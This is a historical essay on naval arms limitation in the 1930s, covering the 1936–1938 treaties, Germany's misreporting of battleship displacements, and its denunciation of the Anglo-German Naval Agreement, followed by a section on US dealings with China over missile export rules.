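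Duff Cooper, the First Lord of the Admiralty from 1937, told the Commons that these rules attacked "the dangers which come from suspicion and from surprise", according to Hansard (1937). They also gave other navies time to respond before a new type of ship was afloat. But the treaty provided no inspectors. Duff Cooper said that governments had to assume other nations would behave honourably, or there was no point in making treaties at all. (Germany later gave false figures under the same rules.)

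A party could declare as many ships as it liked. Another party could not change its own plans that year in response to a large programme, because Article 26 excluded building within the limits from the "change of circumstances" that would justify doing so. The other party had to wait and declare more ships the following year.

### The escalator clauses

Several articles allowed a party to depart from its obligations. It could suspend them in wartime under Article 24. Article 6 allowed it to build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, with 8-inch guns, if it thought any power's cruiser building affected its security. Article 26 allowed it to change its annual programme in response to almost any other development that it judged to affect its security.

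Article 25 applied if a power that was not a party to the treaty authorised, built or acquired a capital ship, carrier or submarine outside its limits. Any party that thought its security required a response could then notify the others of what it meant to do and why. All the parties would consult to keep the departures as small as possible. Three months after the first notification, unless they had agreed otherwise, every party could depart from the limits on any type of ship until the treaty expired.

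A single oversized battleship in a Japanese yard could therefore allow France to build larger submarines, even if the battleship posed no threat to France. The 1930 escalator clause had limited the other parties to a proportionate increase, but Article 25 had no such rule and left any new limit to be agreed in the three months of talks.

A. V. Alexander, who had been First Lord in the last Labour government, told the Commons that the treaty was "mostly paper", since a power that wanted to do as it liked had only to announce that circumstances had changed. Churchill welcomed the "multiplicity of bolt-holes, of emergency exits, escalators and parachutes", because he thought it dangerous to tie the navy too tightly. Duff Cooper defended the escape clauses by arguing that without them a government under real pressure would find an excuse to break the treaty, and that leaving by an agreed procedure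 was better.

The limit on battleship guns rose before the treaty came into force. The 14-inch limit depended on all the Washington powers accepting it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused on 27 March, according to a list of court exhibits on Cultural Japan, a digital archive. The limit then became 16 inches, and the United States reluctantly adopted the larger gun. Britain had already committed itself to five battleships with 14-inch guns, and the other powers were now free to use larger ones.

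### Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan

As soon as the four-month conference ended, Britain asked Germany to accept the same rules in a bilateral treaty. Germany agreed on condition that the Soviet Union, the other large power on the Baltic, did so too. Stanhope thought this legitimate and said that Britain would have asked for the same in Germany's place. The Soviet government did not want to reveal or restrict its Pacific fleet while Japan was not bound by the same rules, and Japan had told Britain in July 1936 that it would not join under existing conditions.

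Britain negotiated with Germany and the Soviet Union separately but at the same time. In December 1936 Bingham reported from London that the main remaining difficulty was a Soviet demand to put 16-inch guns on its first two capital ships. The Foreign Office was still trying to get Japan to accept a 14-inch limit, and an exception for the Soviet Union could have made this harder. Japan's refusal the following March raised the limit for everyone, which removed the problem.

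These talks with outside powers delayed the main treaty, which was due to take effect on 1 January 1937. Britain and France held back their ratifications, although the United States had ratified in May 1936. The old naval treaties had expired, so for more than half of 1937 no limits applied among the great navies. As a stopgap, the signatories had promised to exchange basic particulars of new ships, but only until 1 July.

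#### The Soviet exemptions

Britain signed treaties with Germany and the Soviet Union on 17 July 1937. Both broadly copied the 1936 limits and the rules on advance notice, but the Soviet Union obtained two important exceptions.

Until the Soviet Union reached an agreement with Japan, it did not have to give any information about its Far Eastern fleet or the ships it built there. It still had to report every ship it built in its European yards, including those meant for the Pacific. If Japan built outside the limits, the Soviet Union could do the same in the Far East after notifying Britain, without waiting three months. Germany opposed the Far Eastern exemption and gave way only after long negotiations, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. According to the same report, the exempt ships had to stay in the Far East permanently, which would have met the obvious German worry that they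 might be moved to the Baltic.

Alexander accepted that the Soviet Union needed special treatment, but he warned that the exemption could lead Japan to enlarge its own fleet, citing secret Soviet building as the reason. Britain and the United States would then enlarge theirs in response, and the result, he said, would be "just the same old race all over again."

The other exception concerned cruiser guns. Soviet factories could not yet make 6-inch guns but were already producing a 7.1-inch gun, so Britain let the Soviet Union mount it on up to seven 8,000-ton cruisers. This created a type between the two recognised kinds of cruiser. Alexander observed that a navy that wanted to match it would need a larger gun than the treaty allowed for new ships.

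#### German cruisers and old British ships

Germany's navy was the most likely to want to match the seven Soviet cruisers with 7.1-inch guns. The 1935 agreement entitled Germany to five cruisers with 8-inch guns, based on 35 percent of Britain's fifteen. It had laid down three before the new treaty, and an exchange of notes confirmed its right to the other two. Germany said it would not build them unless special circumstances compelled it to. Under the notes, Germany could decide what counted as special circumstances, and the Soviet cruisers were an obvious candidate.

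Churchill called the result a "foolish tangle". Britain had promised to build no more such cruisers before 1943, while Germany kept the right to build two that would be better protected than any of Britain's. He feared all five as raiders that only a battlecruiser could bring to action. He still gave Germany credit for offering restraint when the Soviet Union had decided to build a surface fleet in the Baltic. The press report on the negotiations, however, predicted that Germany would soon lay down the remaining two.

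Britain also used the talks to fix a flaw in the 1935 agreement. For every old ship that Britain kept in service, Germany could build new ships equal to 35 percent of that ship's tonnage, so the Admiralty had to choose between scrapping useful reserves and letting Germany build a larger fleet. In a declaration attached to the 1937 treaty, Germany accepted that its fleet should have the same proportions of old and new ships as the British one. Germany had few old ships, so the two governments agreed to class those it had built under the Versailles limits as old earlier than normal. Churchill, who had repeatedly criticised the flaw, called the change a definite improvement. Britain could hardly have obtained it through a wider conference, since it concerned only the ratio between the two fleets.

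Both treaties came into force on 4 November 1937, as the Christchurch Press's *Naval Agreement Ratified* (1937) reported.

#### Poland and the Nordic countries

Britain then sought agreements with countries that had smaller navies. Norwegian, Swedish, Danish and Finnish officials had agreed in principle in December 1936 to accept the rules, and agreements with Poland and the four Nordic countries followed in 1938. None of these countries was likely to build a 35,000-ton battleship, so the upper limits hardly restricted them. The duty to announce ships in advance mattered more, especially in the Baltic, where each navy had reason to watch the others.

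Britain had to keep each new treaty consistent with the others. In June 1938 Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, reported that Britain had not yet ratified its agreement with Poland and planned to wait until Poland also accepted a new limit on battleships. The powers were then raising that limit.

### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

The escalator clause in Article 25 came into use because of Japanese ships whose size nobody outside Japan could verify. According to ibiblio, Britain, France and the United States told Japan on 5 February 1938 of "persistent and cumulative reports" of Japanese ships exceeding the treaty limits, and asked for assurances. On 12 February Japan refused to reveal its plans.

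The article applied only if a non-party had authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship, and the American government could not prove that Japan had done so. Hull (1938) admitted in a cable of 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a breach, but argued that Japan's refusal to give information affected American security. The United States therefore used a clause about shipbuilding to respond to Japan's secrecy. Its suspicion was right, as Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937.

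The United States formally invoked the clause at the end of March. It wanted no upper limit on the size or guns of battleships. France said it would exceed 35,000 tons only if another European power did so first, according to Papers Past's *Naval Force*.

Naval experts from the three powers met at the Foreign Office on 12 April, and Kennedy reported their arguments. The French feared that without a new ceiling the continental navies would build larger battleships and then larger ships of other types. Chatfield said that delay was embarrassing Britain because its treaties with Germany and the Soviet Union obliged it to tell both governments what it planned to build. The British argued that even a high limit was better than none.

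Britain's separate treaties gave it a strong reason to press for a new ceiling. They all contained the same escalator clause, as Stanhope had confirmed to the Lords, so if the United States released itself from the limit on battleships and Britain followed, Germany and the Soviet Union could do the same. An American decision about Japan could therefore end the limit in the North Sea and the Baltic.

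Britain reportedly wanted a limit of 42,000 tons. On 3 May the United States said it would accept a limit of 45,000 tons and keep the 16-inch gun. When the British asked for a lower figure, Hull replied that the choice was between 45,000 tons and complete freedom for every party. The United States could insist because it had more building capacity than its partners and less to fear from European battleships.

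On 30 June 1938, Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol setting the limit at 45,000 tons. Britain signed a similar one with Germany the same day and with the Soviet Union on 6 July. Duff Cooper told the Commons that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the powers could agree on. He said that Britain did not intend to build anything above 40,000 tons for the present, and hoped the other European navies would do the same (Hansard, 1938). The protocol did not require this, so Germany was legally free to build up to 45,000 tons.

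When a member asked whether the new limit affected the German ratio, Duff Cooper answered that the proportions would remain exactly the same. The German quota would still grow in absolute terms, by 14,000 tons for each new British battleship of 40,000 tons. Another member asked how Germany could be included, given the Treaty of Versailles. Duff Cooper replied that Britain had had a naval treaty with Germany for some years.

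Italy acceded to the protocol on 2 December 1938, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). That left Japan as the only great naval power not bound by the rules, and it was already building a ship a third larger than the new limit.

### How much the new treaties restrained anyone

Many of the limits matched what governments already meant to build. Britain had proposed a maximum of 25,000 tons for capital ships, but gave this up when, as Time reported, Italy was already building two 35,000-ton ships and France was planning two more. The United States also refused to go below 35,000 tons. The Soviet Union kept the cruiser gun it had in production, and Germany kept its claim to five heavy cruisers. In 1938 the American figure became the limit for all parties.

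The ban on building ships between 8,000 and 17,500 tons is better evidence of restraint. Italy's navy objected to an earlier version of it, which suggests that it ruled out ships that some admirals wanted. The pause in building cruisers with 8-inch guns also disadvantaged Britain in some way, or Churchill would have had no reason to complain about it. The treaties also required Germany and the Soviet Union to give Britain advance notice, which neither had owed it before.

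Lord Lloyd, a Conservative peer, thought British rearmament had helped to secure the new agreements (Hansard, 1937). If so, Germany and the Soviet Union may have accepted the rules partly because Britain could again outbuild them. The Anglo-German agreement of 1935 still made the German treaty easier to reach, because the two admiralties were used to working together and had already settled the size of the German fleet. But it did little to bring about the general limitation of fleets that its negotiators had promised. Alexander calculated that Britain, the United States, Japan, France, Germany and Italy were together spending £354 million on their navies in 1937, up from £191 million three years earlier.

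## What Germany built, what it concealed and how the agreement ended, 1935–1939

Germany never filled the quota that Ribbentrop had obtained in London. When war began in September 1939, its navy had completed about half of the capital ship tonnage that the 1935 agreement allowed, by the figures it had declared to Britain. Those figures were false, but the true tonnage was also well below the limit. By then Hitler had denounced the agreement and approved plans for a fleet far larger than it allowed.

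### The fleet of September 1939

The table compares the German allowance, as calculated in 1935, with the ships in service at the outbreak of war. From 1937 the limit depended on the actual tonnage of the Commonwealth's navies, but British capital ship tonnage changed little before the war. Britain's first new battleship did not enter service until December 1940.

| Ship type | German allowance on the 1935 figures (tons) | In service, September 1939 |
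|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 166,163 | 2 battleships, 3 Panzerschiffe |
| Aircraft carriers | 47,250 | none |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 51,380 | 1 |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 67,270 | 6 |
| Destroyers and torpedo boats | 52,500 | 21 destroyers, about a dozen older torpedo boats |
| Submarines | 23,715 (at 45 percent) | 57 |

The table leaves out two obsolete battleships that entered service in 1908. One of them, the *Schleswig-Holstein*, fired the opening salvos of the war at Danzig, as Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* recounts.

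Germany came closest to its limit in submarines. About thirty of its 57 submarines were coastal boats of 250 tons, and the whole force had a nominal displacement of roughly 23,000 tons. Germany was furthest from its limits in aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, most of which were still under construction.

Capital ships took the longest to build, and their tonnage grew slowly. The next table uses Hoerber's dates and true displacements for each ship. Percentages are of the 166,163 tons Eyres Monsell announced in 1935.

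| Date | Ships entering service | Running total, declared (tons) | Running total, true (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June 1935 | *Deutschland*, *Admiral Scheer* | 20,000 (12%) | 23,800 (14%) |
| January 1936 | *Admiral Graf Spee* | 30,000 (18%) | 35,900 (22%) |
| May 1938 | *Gneisenau* | 56,000 (34%) | 67,700 (41%) |
| January 1939 | *Scharnhorst* | 82,000 (49%) | 99,500 (60%) |
| 1940–41 | *Bismarck*, *Tirpitz* | 152,000 (91%) | 184,100 (111%) |

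The *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* would have put Germany over the 1935 figure if Britain had built nothing. But Britain had five battleships under construction, which would have raised the German limit.

Churchill had feared that Germany would complete its quota by 1939 or 1940, while the Admiralty had expected 1942, which proved much more accurate. On 3 May 1939 Stanhope, by then First Lord, told the Cabinet that Germany was building as fast as it could but could not exceed 35 percent before 1942 or 1943. The cap on total tonnage therefore never limited the size of the German fleet.

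### What slowed German building

German yards had too little space and too few skilled workers for a large programme. The navy also ranked third in Germany's rearmament, behind the army and the air force, and went short of steel and of metals such as copper. Germany lacked the foreign currency to buy more abroad. Its steel production also depended on imported ore, much of it Swedish. Hansen (2005), in *Raeder versus Wegener*, notes that Germany was less self-sufficient in iron ore in 1939 than in 1914.

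Inexperience caused further delays. The Treaty of Versailles had kept German designers from building anything above 10,000 tons. Raeder told the Nuremberg tribunal that the naval command had to keep sending the shipyards supplementary orders during construction (the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* (1946)). Work on the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* started fourteen months late, partly because of design changes and partly because Hitler wanted his agreement with Britain first. He then asked for 15-inch guns, but the turrets would have taken years to develop, so the ships kept their 11-inch guns.

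Germany launched its first aircraft carrier, the *Graf Zeppelin*, in December 1938 but never finished it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *neither navy was ready* (1981), some historians blame the navy's conflict with the air force, which also left the navy without carrier aircraft. The new high-pressure steam engines in destroyers and heavy cruisers were overambitious and broke down frequently, and Hansen says they often gave ships less than half the intended range.

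Hitler began to give the navy more money and materials in 1937, and in January 1939 he put it ahead of the other services. That was too late to affect the fleet that went to war. Britain would have gained little before 1939 by holding out for a lower ratio. Even a quota of 25 percent would have left room for every capital ship Germany completed before the war and for the *Bismarck*, though not for the *Tirpitz*.

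### The false displacement figures

On 13 November 1935 the German naval attaché in London, Captain Erwin Wassner, gave the Admiralty the particulars of Germany's two new battleships, later named *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025) reproduces these particulars. Wassner correctly reported a waterline length of 226 metres and a beam of 30 metres, but the standard displacement he gave, 26,000 tons, was incorrect.

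A German navy paper of 18 February 1938 listed the true figures beside those notified to Britain. It survives in translation as the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938). The percentages below are calculated from it.

| Ships | Notified (tons) | True (tons) | True figure higher by | Notified draught (m) | True draught (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
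| *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% | 7.50 | 8.55 |
| *Bismarck*, *Tirpitz* | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% | 7.90 | 8.69 |
| "H", a planned class | 46,850, 45,000 or 43,000 | 56,200 | 20–31% | 8.40, 8.15 or 7.85 | 9.60 |

The first four ships together had 24,000 tons of undeclared displacement, nearly enough for another *Scharnhorst* at its official size.

The two pairs broke different rules. The *Scharnhorst*, at 31,300 tons, was within the international limit of 35,000 tons for a capital ship, but Germany reported a false tonnage and so used less of its quota. The *Bismarck*, at 41,700 tons, also exceeded the size limit that Germany accepted in July 1937. A year later Britain and Germany raised that limit to 45,000 tons, which would have made the ship legal if Germany had declared its true tonnage, but Germany kept to the false figure.

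American prosecutors read the paper out at Nuremberg on 27 November 1945, according to the trial transcript on the French history site PHDN (1945). Raeder did not dispute the violation when he gave evidence the following May. He said the navy, expecting to have few battleships, had tried to make them as hard to sink as possible. Designers divided the hulls into more compartments, which added steel and made the ships heavier and deeper than planned. He denied that the extra weight was related to stronger guns and said Germany had not exceeded its total tonnage limit before the war.

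The claim about total tonnage agrees with the figures for ships in service. The technical explanation may well account for the first four ships' weight, but it does not explain why Germany misreported it. It also fails for the planned "H" class, which the navy had not begun building in February 1938, so nothing could have gone wrong during construction. Naval staff already knew the true displacement and were choosing among three false figures, each with a matching false draught. One department advised against notifying a larger tonnage than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan was likely to publish, so that nobody could hold Germany responsible for an arms race.

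Germany began concealing its naval plans before the agreement was signed. Raeder testified that in June 1934 he and Hitler discussed a ship design that would reach 25,000 or 26,000 tons once it had a third gun turret. The legal limit was still 10,000 tons. Hitler did not want to disclose the design while he hoped for a deal with Britain.

### Why the Admiralty missed the difference

The Admiralty broadly accepted the declared displacements. It had no right to inspect German ships, and the false figures were consistent with one another. A ship displaces its own weight of water, so its displacement depends on its length, beam and draught and on how fully the hull fills the box those dimensions form. On the notified figures, the *Scharnhorst* and *Bismarck* both filled about 51 percent of that box, when in fact they filled about 54 and 55 percent respectively. The lower figure implied a slim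 hull, which was plausible for a fast ship.

Observers could check a ship's length and beam from a photograph. Draught was harder to use as evidence because it varied with the load. Standard displacement excluded fuel, so a ship at sea sat deeper than its official draught, and an observer who noticed the difference could attribute it to the fuel on board.

British planners also had an innocent explanation for the *Bismarck*'s broad hull and shallow draught, which they took as a sign that Germany was designing for the Baltic. They were partly right. Raeder said the navy had wanted broad, shallow ships, but so that they could pass through the shallow mouths of the Elbe, Weser and Jade at any state of the tide. The added steel then made the ships sit too deep for this.

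Some in London suspected Germany of cheating. The Centre for Maritime Historical Studies lists a 1996 article by Maiolo on the Admiralty's technical intelligence whose title quotes the remark "I Believe the Hun is Cheating". The suspicion was hard to act on because Britain could have lost the agreement, which the Admiralty valued, by accusing Germany without proof.

At the Nuremberg trial, Raeder's counsel suggested that any expert would have noticed a 10,000-ton ship growing to 26,000 tons, and Raeder agreed. The lie that mattered after 1935 was declaring 26,000 tons instead of 31,300, a smaller discrepancy that was much harder to detect.

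### Did the ratio steer Germany away from commerce raiding?

Maiolo and other naval historians argue that the agreement served Britain well because it led Germany to build the balanced fleet that Captain King had thought least dangerous, instead of a fleet of raiders. The ratio applied to each type of ship, so Germany's programme came to resemble a smaller Royal Navy.

Germany laid down five heavy cruisers and two aircraft carriers, as many as its quota allowed in those categories. German admirals working only from their own needs would probably not have arrived at the same numbers.

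Commander Hellmuth Heye, the German navy's senior operations officer, reached King's conclusion independently. In May 1938, when the navy began to plan for war with Britain, he studied how Germany might fight it. He saw no realistic prospect that a balanced German fleet could defeat the Royal Navy. He recommended a war on trade by submarines, light cruisers and Panzerschiffe operating together, and criticised the existing building priorities. Other senior officers took up the idea, but Hitler wanted battleships and overruled them.

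Germany went to war with 57 submarines, nearly half of them suitable for longer voyages. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarine arm, thought he needed 300 to defeat Britain and did not have them until 1943. The *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* cost nearly 150 million Reichsmarks each, and the *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* nearly 250 million each. The money spent on these four ships would have bought more than a hundred additional submarines of the standard Atlantic type. Stanovich, in *The Failure of German Naval Force Design, 1928–39*, attributes Germany's failure to cut Britain's sea lanes to prewar mistakes such as this.

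So Britain did benefit from the German choice of ships. The harder question is how much the agreement had to do with that choice.

The best evidence against the agreement having had a large effect is what Hitler did after he lost interest in it. In December 1937 he ordered six battleships with 16-inch guns. Even at 35,000 tons each, they would have brought German capital ships to 362,000 tons, more than twice the 1935 figure. He was no longer planning within the ratio, but he still put battleships first. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises Maiolo's argument as saying that Hitler did not listen to his naval staff and so gave Britain an advantage. This argument gives more weight to Hitler's judgement than to the notes of June 1935.

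The history of the submarine clause also suggests that the agreement did not strongly restrain German building. Germany could have claimed parity at any time but waited until December 1938. Parity would have allowed it about a hundred Atlantic boats of 500 tons. It had so much unused battleship tonnage that the matching cuts in other types would have had no practical effect for years. The ordinary limit of 45 percent may still have held building back a little, since the 57 boats came so close to it. If so, that was because Germany chose not to use the exception.

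Germany also neglected submarines for other reasons. The Royal Navy encouraged the belief that ASDIC, its underwater sound-detection device, had largely solved the submarine problem, and the German navy failed to discover how limited the device was. German planners had also spent most of the interwar years preparing to fight Poland and France, and battleships made sense against France's new *Dunkerque* and *Strasbourg*. Raeder said that the French ships were the model for the *Scharnhorst*, and that the *Bismarck* received 15-inch guns because France was fitting them to its next class.

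The agreement also gets too much credit for ending the Panzerschiffe. Raeder testified that he decided in 1934 to turn the fourth and fifth into larger ships. The *Dunkerque* influenced his decision, and his expectation of a pact with Britain may have as well.

#### Were the battleships raiders?

Another objection is that Germany never built a balanced fleet in King's sense. Hansen argues that Raeder wanted long-range warships of every type that could scatter British forces and attack convoys. By his figures, the *Scharnhorst* was designed to steam 10,000 nautical miles at 17 knots, about twice the range of German capital ships in the First World War. From 1937 Germany also launched fast supply ships that could refuel warships at sea. *To Die Gallantly* (Hooker, 2021) also rejects the charge of myopia and attributes the surface fleet to careful assessments of the First World War and newer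 technology.

The best evidence for this view is the cruise of the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* in early 1941. In sixty days, with the help of six supply ships, they sank or captured 22 merchant ships of 115,622 tons. Hansen says that none of the great submarine attacks on a single convoy achieved as much. British intelligence had feared before the war that Germany would use its large ships in just this way.

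But he also calls the cruise the high point of German surface operations. The *Bismarck* sailed to raid commerce in May 1941, and British ships sank it within days. Battleships could attack trade, but losing one meant losing years of construction work, and submarines could do the same job more cheaply. Hansen's evidence shows that Raeder had a coherent use for the ships he was given, but not that they were the best ships for a war against Britain.

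The ratio probably shaped the smaller parts of the programme, such as the carriers and heavy cruisers, and gave the battleships Hitler wanted a respectable legal basis. Britain could do little to keep him focused on battleships. If he had accepted Heye's advice in 1938, the submarine clause would have let him follow much of it without breaking the agreement.

### Threats, submarines and Plan Z, 1937–1939

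Hitler had expected the agreement to lead to an alliance. When it did not, he began to treat it as something Britain might lose. In November 1937 he told Lord Halifax, then a visiting British minister, that it was the only part of Anglo-German relations that had not been wrecked. Five months later Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, told the British ambassador, Sir Nevile Henderson, that the agreement had been a mistake. He said Germany had got nothing in exchange and would build up to 100 percent of the British fleet if Britain remained hostile.

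The Admiralty and Foreign Office told Henderson that Göring's threat was clearly a bluff. Germany could reach parity only if Britain stopped building for years, which Britain would not do. The threat still had some value because both departments were anxious to keep the agreement. Without it, they would be uncertain of German intentions, and they could hardly imagine a general understanding with Germany that did not include it.

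Hitler made a similar threat to Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, during the Czechoslovak crisis of September 1938. He said that if Britain meant to make clear that it might intervene in a continental war, the political conditions for the naval agreement no longer existed. Chamberlain responded by including the agreement in the declaration that he and Hitler signed at Munich on 30 September. They described it and the Munich settlement as symbolic of their peoples' desire never to go to war with one another again. Chamberlain wanted to strengthen the agreement, but he also tied a limit on warships to the general state of relations with Germany. The notes of 1935 contained no such link.

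In October reports reached London that Germany was considering denouncing the agreement, and Halifax, now foreign secretary, used them in Cabinet to argue for a tougher policy. On about 10 December, Germany gave notice that it would build up to parity in submarines. It also claimed its full allowance of heavy cruisers, including the two it had promised in 1937 not to build unless special circumstances arose.

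Germany cited a Soviet threat. According to Hoerber, the background was the 1936 Montreux agreement on the Turkish straits, which would close the Bosporus in wartime if Turkey was neutral and so let the Soviet Union concentrate its naval forces in the Baltic. Britain could discuss the submarines but had no veto.

Halifax told the German ambassador that he would treat the discussion as a test of German sincerity. British and German officers met in Berlin on 30 December, and Admiral Cunningham also spoke to Raeder for the British. The Germans would not give way, and the British concluded that Germany did not want the talks to succeed. Germany had kept to the letter of the agreement but had shown that it no longer cared about British goodwill.

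#### A fleet of 797 ships

Four weeks later, on 27 January 1939, Hitler approved Plan Z, a building programme that was to run until 1948. He had rejected Raeder's first proposal, a fleet centred on raiders with fewer battleships, and the approved plan had more ships of every type. Hansen counts thirteen battleships and battlecruisers, four aircraft carriers and fifteen Panzerschiffe. The plan also included 249 submarines, and the whole fleet was to number 797 vessels.

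Britain could not plausibly have built enough ships to make this plan legal. At the true displacement given in the German navy's 1938 paper, the six "H" battleships alone came to 337,200 tons. For that to be 35 percent of the Commonwealth's capital ship tonnage, the Commonwealth would have needed about 963,000 tons, roughly twice what it had.

The plan was also impractical. By 1948 the navy would have needed about six million tons of fuel a year, while planners expected Germany to produce less than two million tons of oil and 1.34 million of diesel fuel for all users. Only two of the large new ships had been laid down when war broke out, and Germany cancelled both.

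In September 1938 Admiral Rolf Carls, commenting on a draft study of naval war against Britain, wrote that Germany could probably not become a world power by peaceful means and would have to prepare for war with Britain, France and perhaps the Soviet Union. His opinion is in the same Nuremberg Trials Project file as the displacement figures.

### The denunciation and the British reply

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. On 31 March Chamberlain told the Commons that the British government would at once give Poland "all support in their power" if any action clearly threatened its independence and the Poles resisted. *The British War Blue Book*, on ibiblio, reprints the promise. The next day Hitler spoke at Wilhelmshaven, where the navy was launching the *Tirpitz*. He said that Germany's worst error before 1914 had been to see Britain encircling it and not act in time, and he threatened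 to end the naval agreement.

Germany also stopped sharing information about its shipbuilding. Britain could tolerate this or protest, but a protest would give Hitler an excuse to leave the agreement. He denounced it in the Reichstag on 28 April without waiting for one, and Germany set out its reasons in a memorandum dated 27 April.

In WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* (1939), Germany argued that Britain had already ended the agreement, and did not claim any right to withdraw. Germany said it had accepted the ratio on the understanding that the two countries would never again fight each other, which Britain had confirmed at Munich. It argued that Britain now intended to oppose Germany in any European war, even one that did not touch British interests, and that this policy of encirclement had "unilaterally deprived" the agreement of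 its basis. Germany said the same policy had ended the duty to exchange information, which depended on mutual confidence.

Britain took eight weeks to answer. In its reply of 23 June, available on WW2DB, it denied that it would oppose Germany in every war and said the guarantees would take effect only if Germany attacked the countries concerned. It said the agreement was meant to bring stability to naval building and avoid needless competition. Two countries on bad terms could still benefit from that, it argued, so poor relations were no reason to end the agreement.

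The British reply was strongest on procedure. The 1935 notes had no exit clause, and Germany had not used their procedure for changing the ratio. It had neither claimed that other powers' building had upset the naval balance nor consulted Britain. The 1937 agreement, which required the exchange of information, was to run until the end of 1942. Britain added that even if Germany meant only to record that the agreement had lost its force, it should have raised the matter before it stopped complying.

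The German argument resembles the recognised legal doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances may release a state from a treaty. But the doctrine requires that the circumstance was essential to the agreement, and the notes of 1935 did not mention British neutrality in Europe. Germany's best evidence was the Munich declaration, which came three years later.

Hitler may have believed that the agreement included an unwritten bargain. Chatfield, who had become minister for the coordination of defence, told the Cabinet in May 1939 that Hitler had persuaded himself that Britain had given him a free hand in Eastern Europe in return for the ratio. Chamberlain said that Britain had never agreed to this, and that he had first heard of the idea when he met Hitler in September 1938. Chatfield later suggested that, given the misunderstanding, it might be better to let the agreement go.

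Even if Hitler was sincere, his building plans already required him to break the agreement before the guarantee to Poland. He had approved Plan Z two months before the guarantee and had ordered six more battleships more than a year before that. The guarantee gave him an occasion to leave the agreement.

In the same memorandum, Germany promised to keep the limits on individual ships' size and guns. Those limits allowed battleships of 45,000 tons, about 11,000 tons less than the navy's true figure for the "H" class. Britain welcomed the promise in principle but pointed out that limits on size could not create confidence without an exchange of information. It asked whether Germany still accepted the 8,000-ton limit for new cruisers, and how any new agreement would prevent one side from leaving without the other's consent.

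Britain also cancelled the forecasts of its fleet for 1942 and 1943, which it had been giving Germany so that Germany could plan to use its full quota. In July, three weeks after the reply, a Hamburg yard laid down the first of the "H" battleships.

### The agreement as a warning

British officials had come to treat the agreement as a test of German intentions, reasoning that Germany would keep to it if it meant to live peacefully with Britain. For most of the time the agreement was in force, Germany appeared to pass. It was below its quota, sent in the required particulars and signed further agreements in 1937 and 1938. But staying below the quota was weak evidence of good faith, because Germany could not build faster, and the particulars of its largest ships were false.

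The submarine clause worked better because it obliged Germany to announce a change of policy, and the notice of December 1938 reached London nine months before the war. The British then learned more from the Germans' attitude in Berlin than from the number of submarines. Reports that Germany might leave the agreement had already helped Halifax make his case in October. But Britain did not learn through the agreement about the battleships ordered in December 1937, or about Plan Z when Hitler approved it.

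By the time Germany denounced the agreement, it had annexed Austria, dismembered Czechoslovakia and occupied Prague, and Britain had promised to fight for Poland. Germany's actions on land were plainer evidence of Hitler's intentions than the denunciation was. Hoerber nonetheless credits the denunciation with making Germany's aggressive intent clear and ending the priority that Britain had given to defending its empire. It did strengthen the case in London for containing Germany through alliances, as did reports that June of faster German shipbuilding.

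## Later dealings with states outside an arms regime, 1987–2026

Since the late 1980s the United States has dealt with powers outside an arms regime in three ways. It asked China to follow missile export rules without joining the group that wrote them, and it persuaded the world's nuclear suppliers to make an exception for India. It also made nuclear treaties with Moscow that left China out, even as China's forces grew.

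Unlike the naval treaties, the missile and nuclear suppliers' rules restrict what members sell, not what they own. An outsider can weaken such rules by exporting freely or by getting goods that suppliers deny to other countries in the same position.

### China and the missile export rules

The Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR, began in 1987 as an understanding between the United States and six allies. Its members restrict exports of missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with the parts and technology to make them. Its Guidelines set a common policy, and its Annex lists the goods it covers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, the regime is voluntary and has no legal authority. American law, however, required sanctions on foreign companies that sold the listed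 goods, unless the president waived them.

China, which had no part in drafting the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), was selling missile technology to Pakistan. In 1991 and again in 1993, the US government found that China had sent Pakistan components for the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile (Kan, *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 1996). Each time, the United States imposed sanctions, then lifted them after China agreed to follow the MTCR's terms without becoming a member.

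It was never clear exactly what China had accepted. A State Department fact sheet of 1996 described a Chinese commitment to both the Guidelines and the Annex. But according to a Senate committee report of September 2000, the department had told Congress that China accepted only the Guidelines. If so, China had agreed to an export policy but not to the list of goods it covered.

#### The bargain of November 2000

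In February 2000 the Clinton administration stopped processing applications from American companies to launch satellites on Chinese rockets, to press China over its missile exports. On 21 November China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, which it defined by the MTCR's figures for payload and range. It also promised to publish a list of goods that would need an export licence.

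Less than an hour later, the State Department announced the American side of the bargain (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). The United States would resume processing satellite applications. It would also waive the sanctions that its law required for earlier Chinese help to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, and penalise the Pakistani and Iranian buyers instead. The Clinton administration had taken eight years to find that the earlier transfers included complete M-11 missiles.

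The United States did not need the other MTCR members' approval for this bargain, because it was asking China to accept rules they already followed and gave up only penalties under its own law and a block on its own companies. The bargain therefore resembled Britain's treaties of July 1937, which extended the London limits to Germany and the Soviet Union, more than the 1935 agreement, which set aside limits that Germany also owed to France and Italy.

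The waiver also covered only past transfers, according to State Department spokesman Richard Boucher in the Washington File's *Excerpts of Boucher Statement* (2000). The United States could resume sanctions if China broke its word, whereas Britain had consented to the German fleet permanently.

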